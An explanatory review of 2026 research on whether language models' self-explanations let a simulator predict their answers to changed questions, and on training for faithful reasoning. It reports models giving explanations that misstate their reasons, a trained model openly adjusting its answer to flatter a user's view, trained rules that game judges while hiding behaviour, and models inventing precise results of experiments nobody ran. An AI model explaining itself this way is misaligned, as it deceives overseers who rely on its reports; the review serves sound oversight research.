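Counterfactual simulation is another way to stop written explanations from scoring well by repeating the answer. The simulator reads the explanation of one answer and predicts the model's answer to a changed question. In 2026, three research groups trained language models to explain their own behaviour and used versions of this test as the training reward, the evaluation, or both.

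### Predicting the answer to a changed question

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to written explanations and called the property it measures counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to also answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" The explanation passes the test if the model does answer yes, even though that answer is wrong.

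GPT-4 failed a similar test. It answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to find in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, do not commonly eat pork. The explanation was reasonable, but it would lead a reader to expect the same answer for pork belly, which GPT-4 said is not hard to find there.

Chen and colleagues had language models write roughly ten variations of the question for each explanation of a yes-or-no answer. People then used the explanation to infer the model's answers, skipping any question it did not settle. Precision, the share of these inferences that matched the model's real answers, was about 80 per cent for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It did not correlate with how convincing people found the explanations.

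Chen and colleagues tested whether precision can detect bad explanations by having a model generate explanations supporting the answer it had not given. Precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent.

### What the original answer already predicts

When the question changes, an explanation that restates the original answer no longer guarantees a correct prediction. It can still help, because many changes don't affect the answer. If 80 per cent of the changed questions get the same answer as the original, a simulator that reads only "The answer is yes" and always predicts yes will be right 80 per cent of the time, without any information about the model's reasons.

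The check with forced explanations does not rule this out. In the same example, a simulator that carried over the wrong answer would be right only 20 per cent of the time, so precision would fall sharply even if the simulator ignored the reasons. Chen and colleagues' instructions give some protection, since "The answer is yes" does not show how to answer another question and a careful reader would skip that question. A language model used as the simulator may not skip it.

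A better safeguard is to measure accuracy both with and without the explanation, giving the simulator the original answer each time. The table continues the example, assuming that a simulator without the original answer can only guess between yes and no, and that a good reason reveals half of the cases where the answer changes.

| Explanation | Accuracy with it | Gain if the baseline lacks the original answer | Gain if the baseline includes it |
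|---|---|---|---|
| Restated answer | 80% | 30 points | 0 points |
| Good reason | 90% | 40 points | 10 points |

When both conditions include the original answer, the restatement adds nothing the simulator did not already have.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use this design and divide the gain by the largest gain possible. The result is normalized simulatability gain, or NSG. If A is the simulator's accuracy, then:

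NSG = (A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

The good reason in the table has an NSG of 0.1 / 0.2 = 50 per cent, because it removes half of the simulator's errors. An NSG of zero means the explanation did not help, and a negative NSG means it made the simulator's predictions worse.

The choice of baseline can change how a model ranks. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, gave the same answer to nearly every question in a dataset. When the baseline left out the original question and answer, its explanations appeared to help more than those of any larger Qwen 3 model. When both conditions included the original answer, it had the lowest NSG of all 18 models studied.

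### The case for untrained self-explanations

Mayne and colleagues' main experiments are favourable to self-explanations. The 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, made two-way judgments about cases from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease. In most datasets, the changed question described another real case that differed in at most two features. The experiments used 7,000 pairs of questions, with five language models as simulators.

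Every model's explanations improved the simulators' predictions on average, with an NSG between 11.0 and 36.5 per cent. With GPT-5.2's explanations, the simulators' accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.1 per cent. Nobody had trained these models to do well on this test, so the gains cannot come from optimizing against the simulators.

Some failures don't show in the averages. Between about 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five simulators to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation was that it avoids active measures when the numbers are equal, but it chose to swerve when the genders were swapped. Across all the moral dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations had an NSG of −30.4 per cent.

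The simulators' errors also make the result harder to interpret. When the model's answer stayed the same, simulators without an explanation wrongly predicted a change in 17 to 39 per cent of cases. Explanations reduced this to between 12 and 20 per cent. A good explanation should reduce these errors by identifying which features do not matter, but an explanation could also reduce them just by making the original answer seem firmer.

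In the 80 per cent example, suppose a simulator has the original answer but wrongly predicts a change in 30 per cent of the cases where the answer stays the same, and detects half of the real changes. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 66 per cent. If a restatement leads the simulator to repeat the original answer every time, accuracy rises to 80 per cent. This gives an NSG of 41 per cent, higher than any model's score in the study. Giving the simulator the original answer in both conditions therefore removes the restatement's advantage only if the simulator already uses that answer well.

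The reported figures are consistent with such an effect. With Qwen3-32B as the simulator, explanations raised accuracy by 11.9 points and reduced false predictions of change by 18.4 points. If answers stayed the same in more than about 65 per cent of pairs, that reduction would account for the whole gain in accuracy. For Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest simulator, the threshold is 89 per cent, so its smaller gain of 4.8 points is harder to explain in this way.

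Mayne and colleagues' closest test for leakage replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. If any plausible defence of the answer were enough, the replacements should work equally well. They worked almost as well, providing about nine-tenths of the NSG for each family of models. The models' own explanations added between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points.

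The researchers take this remainder as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that outsiders lack. A restated answer cannot explain this part of the gain. The other nine-tenths may come from reasons that different models share, from firmer belief in the original answer, or from both. Comparing the explanations with a sentence that only repeats the answer would help separate these two causes.

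*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also compares predictions before and after the explanation, with both people and language models as simulators. According to Mayne and colleagues, its results are positive too.

### Rewarding reasoning that helps a simulator

Mayne and colleagues suggest that NSG could serve as a training reward. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, had a similar idea. They trained the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The method works as follows:

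1. The model reasons about a question and answers it. It also answers a changed version of the question separately.
2. A simulator predicts the second answer from the two questions, the first answer and the reasoning. An "outcome-only" simulator makes the same prediction without the reasoning.
3. If none of the sampled reasoning leads to a correct prediction, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it, with up to ten attempts.
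4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely. Cases in which the reasoning turned a wrong prediction into a right one, or the reverse, count for more.

In the 2020 training game, the simulator predicted the same output that the explanation described, so the reward needed a separate penalty for leaking that output. Here the outcome-only simulator is already given the original answer, so reasoning that only repeats it should not count as helpful.

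In most of the experiments, the original question included a planted cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and the changed question left it out. The training cues changed the answers that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, gave on about 35 per cent of general-knowledge questions. A simulator that always predicted no change in the answer would therefore be right about 65 per cent of the time.

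To avoid rewarding this, Hase and Potts report a score called the G-mean:

G-mean = √( share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers recognized )

A simulator that never predicts a change detects no influenced answers, so its G-mean is zero.

Training raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. The outcome-only simulator's score stayed about the same, so the improvement came from the reasoning and not from more predictable answers. On one dataset of sentence pairs, the simulator detected 12 per cent of influenced answers before training and 87 per cent afterwards, with false alarms below 3 per cent. On general-knowledge questions, training beat the best prompt by 25 points for Qwen3-235B and the best reasoning-effort setting by 35 points for gpt-oss-120b.

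In one example, a user describes eating her husband's last doughnut, asks whether this was morally unacceptable, and adds that she thinks it was not. Before training, the model's reasoning noted her opinion but gave other grounds for agreeing with it. After training, the reasoning first concluded that most people would call it unacceptable, then continued, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The simulator could now predict that the model would give the opposite answer if she had not given her opinion.

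A statement that the hint changed the answer is useful to someone monitoring the model. But every question had two options, so the statement also reveals the model's answer without the hint, which is what the simulator has to predict. The outcome-only simulator controls for the original answer, but it does not test whether the reasoning explains the decision more generally or only predicts what happens when the hint is removed.

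Another experiment shows how much the method depends on predictable changes. Hase and Potts put the hint in the changed question instead of the original one, so the model had to describe how a hint would affect it without knowing which of six hints would appear. The model guessed, and if its reasoning discussed a marked answer key but the changed question mentioned a professor, the reasoning did not help the simulator.

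The gains were also much smaller when a language model wrote more varied changes, such as replacing "most" with "least" or asking about something else. Hase and Potts kept only the changed questions on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the correct answer, so the simulator could not succeed by solving the task itself. On these questions, accuracy rose by about two points.

On two of the four datasets, the reasoning became more helpful. Its advantage over the outcome-only simulator grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on one and from 1.5 to 3 on the other. On the remaining two, the outcome-only simulator improved as well, because the model's answers had become easier to predict. On general-knowledge questions, training with varied changes did not help.

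Giving a high weight to cases where the reasoning turns a wrong prediction into a right one rewards the model for following hints as well as for mentioning them. These cases arise only when the outcome-only simulator is wrong, which usually happens when a hint has changed the model's answer. Hase and Potts set the weight at 5, which kept the influence of hints roughly constant in large models, and found that higher weights could increase that influence.

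### Training explanations and behaviour to agree

An explanation can also become more accurate if the behaviour changes to match it. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trained models in both directions. The model explains how it handles a kind of request, and separately responds to a request of that kind. A reward measures whether the two agree. If λ is the weight on changing behaviour, then:

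loss = λ × behaviour loss + (1 − λ) × explanation loss

With λ = 0, training adjusts only the explanations, and with λ = 1, only the behaviour. A value of 0.5 adjusts both.

The first experiment used imaginary coins. Llama-3.1-8B had learned to imitate flips of 100 coins with different biases, but could not report the biases of coins for which it had seen only flips. Explanation training rewarded it for stating a probability of heads that fitted its own flips. For h heads and t tails, the reward was:

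[ h ln p + t ln(1 − p) ] / (h + t)

The reward is highest when the stated probability p equals the share of heads. The explanation is a single number, so it cannot raise the reward through vague or suggestive wording. On coins left out of this training, the fit between the reports and the model's own flips (R², where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model trained directly on the correct biases of the other coins reached 0.62.

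In the second experiment, the model's explanations were rules in ordinary language that described what it would refuse and allow within a category, such as requests that involve personal information. Eight copies of the model, prompted to favour or reject different moral theories, then judged whether a response followed the rule. Pres and colleagues used several judges because earlier versions of the training often produced rules like "be safe", which almost any response can satisfy.

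For the evaluation, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without the rule. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

| Training | Accuracy without the rule | NSG | Accuracy with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | −9% | about 71% |
| Explanations only | 73.2% | 81% | about 95% |
| Behaviour only | 78.5% | −29% | about 72% |

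Behaviour training made the model easier to predict without any explanation, raising prediction accuracy from 73.0 to 78.5 per cent. It also reduced the success rate of attacks on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, from 15 to 0.5 per cent. Pres and colleagues suggest that the original rules were vague, so training to satisfy them pushed the model towards generic good behaviour that an outsider would expect anyway. A comparison run that rewarded responses without reference to any rule raised accuracy further, to 81.5 per cent.

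A score without a baseline could reward this kind of simplification, since a model that refused every request and described itself that way would be perfectly predictable. Pres and colleagues added a separate judge to penalize unwarranted refusals, and NSG gives no credit for predictions that are just as good without the explanation.

The NSG of 81 per cent for explanation training is by far the largest gain in these studies. The model writes each rule for a whole category of requests, without seeing its own response, so the rule cannot leak the answer to a particular request. But it can convey a general tendency. In one example, from the category of requests about AI identity and human control, the user asked for a company policy that would give an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritize. Before training, the rule concerned statements about the model's inner workings.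 After explanation training, it mentioned instructions for hacking credit card systems, methods of suicide and physical harm.

The model wrote the policy both times, yet the judges' score rose from 0 to 1. Their instructions were to reject any rule that addressed a different topic, but they accepted this one. The new rule makes compliance easier to predict because it suggests that the model refuses only extreme requests, but it gives no criterion for requests about human control.

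If the model complied with most of the 400 borderline requests, rules of this kind could account for much of the gain just by leading Gemini to predict fewer refusals. Pres and colleagues did not test for this directly. A test could give the simulator the model's overall refusal rate in both conditions.

A further test has a similar weakness, because the rule being tested helps determine the test requests. Gemini wrote new requests that the model should refuse under each rule, and the share the model did refuse rose from 36 to 92 per cent after explanation training. But if a rule names only severe harms, the requests will tend to involve severe harms, which the model would probably refuse anyway. One such request asked how to engineer a deadly virus. Gemini was told to stay close to the boundary, but the location of that boundary also depended on the rule.

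The method also needs training data in which the model's behaviour varies. Qwen3-8B rarely refused anything in the training data, so vague and precise rules fitted its behaviour equally well, and explanation training produced only limited gains.

### When trained explanations mislead strong simulators

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) used a broader set of behaviours. Its system, CHIVE, searches real conversations for surprising responses and investigates each one by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

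Each test item is a claim that a particular edit changes how often a behaviour occurs. A claim counts as true if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed by at most 15. True and false claims are about equally common, so always predicting "no change" is right only about half the time, compared with 80 per cent in the earlier example. The simulator sees the whole conversation in both conditions, so an explanation that repeats the model's response gives it no new information.

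The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their own surprising responses. The models learned to imitate the investigators' reports, which list causes and the experiments that support them. The smaller model was trained on about 22,000 reports and the larger one on about 34,000. Unlike Hase and Potts, the researchers did not reward the models for a simulator's success.

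Five simulators of different strengths then judged claims about new cases. Explanations from the untrained models did not help any of them. Explanations from the trained models helped the weaker simulators but made the stronger ones less accurate. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to confident, specific and often wrong claims about what would change the behaviour. The reports used in training contain measured results, such as how often an error occurred after a particular edit. A model that imitates them can write equally precise results for experiments that nobody ran.

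The smaller model's explanations of planted hints show a similar problem. When users gave their opinion in a question about a moral dispute, the untrained model almost never cited that opinion as a reason for its answer. After training, it cited the opinion in 84 per cent of cases where the opinion had changed the answer and in 82 per cent of cases where it had not. It had learned to name a plausible cause but not to recognize when that cause applied. The larger model distinguished the two kinds of case better, citing the opinion in 61 per cent of the first and 31 per cent of the second.

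These results do not contradict those of Mayne and colleagues, because the tasks differ. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to explain a classification based on a short list of features than an odd mistake in a long conversation. The simulators may also have had less room to improve, since the strongest ones already predicted well from the conversation alone. The training rewarded imitation, so the study does not show what would have happened if it had rewarded a strong simulator's accuracy instead.

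A simpler form of training worked better. Karvonen and colleagues asked the models directly whether a given edit would change their behaviour, and trained them on the correct yes-or-no answers. Both models improved on new conversations, prompts from a different source and planted hints. On new conversations, they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the same text.

This skill did not seem to depend on self-knowledge. Qwen3-8B, when trained on data about Llama-3.1-8B, predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama itself did, and the same held with the models swapped. The yes-or-no format also requires the person asking to think of the right edit first, which is the hardest part. An open-ended explanation could reveal a cause that nobody had suspected, but training failed to make such explanations reliable.
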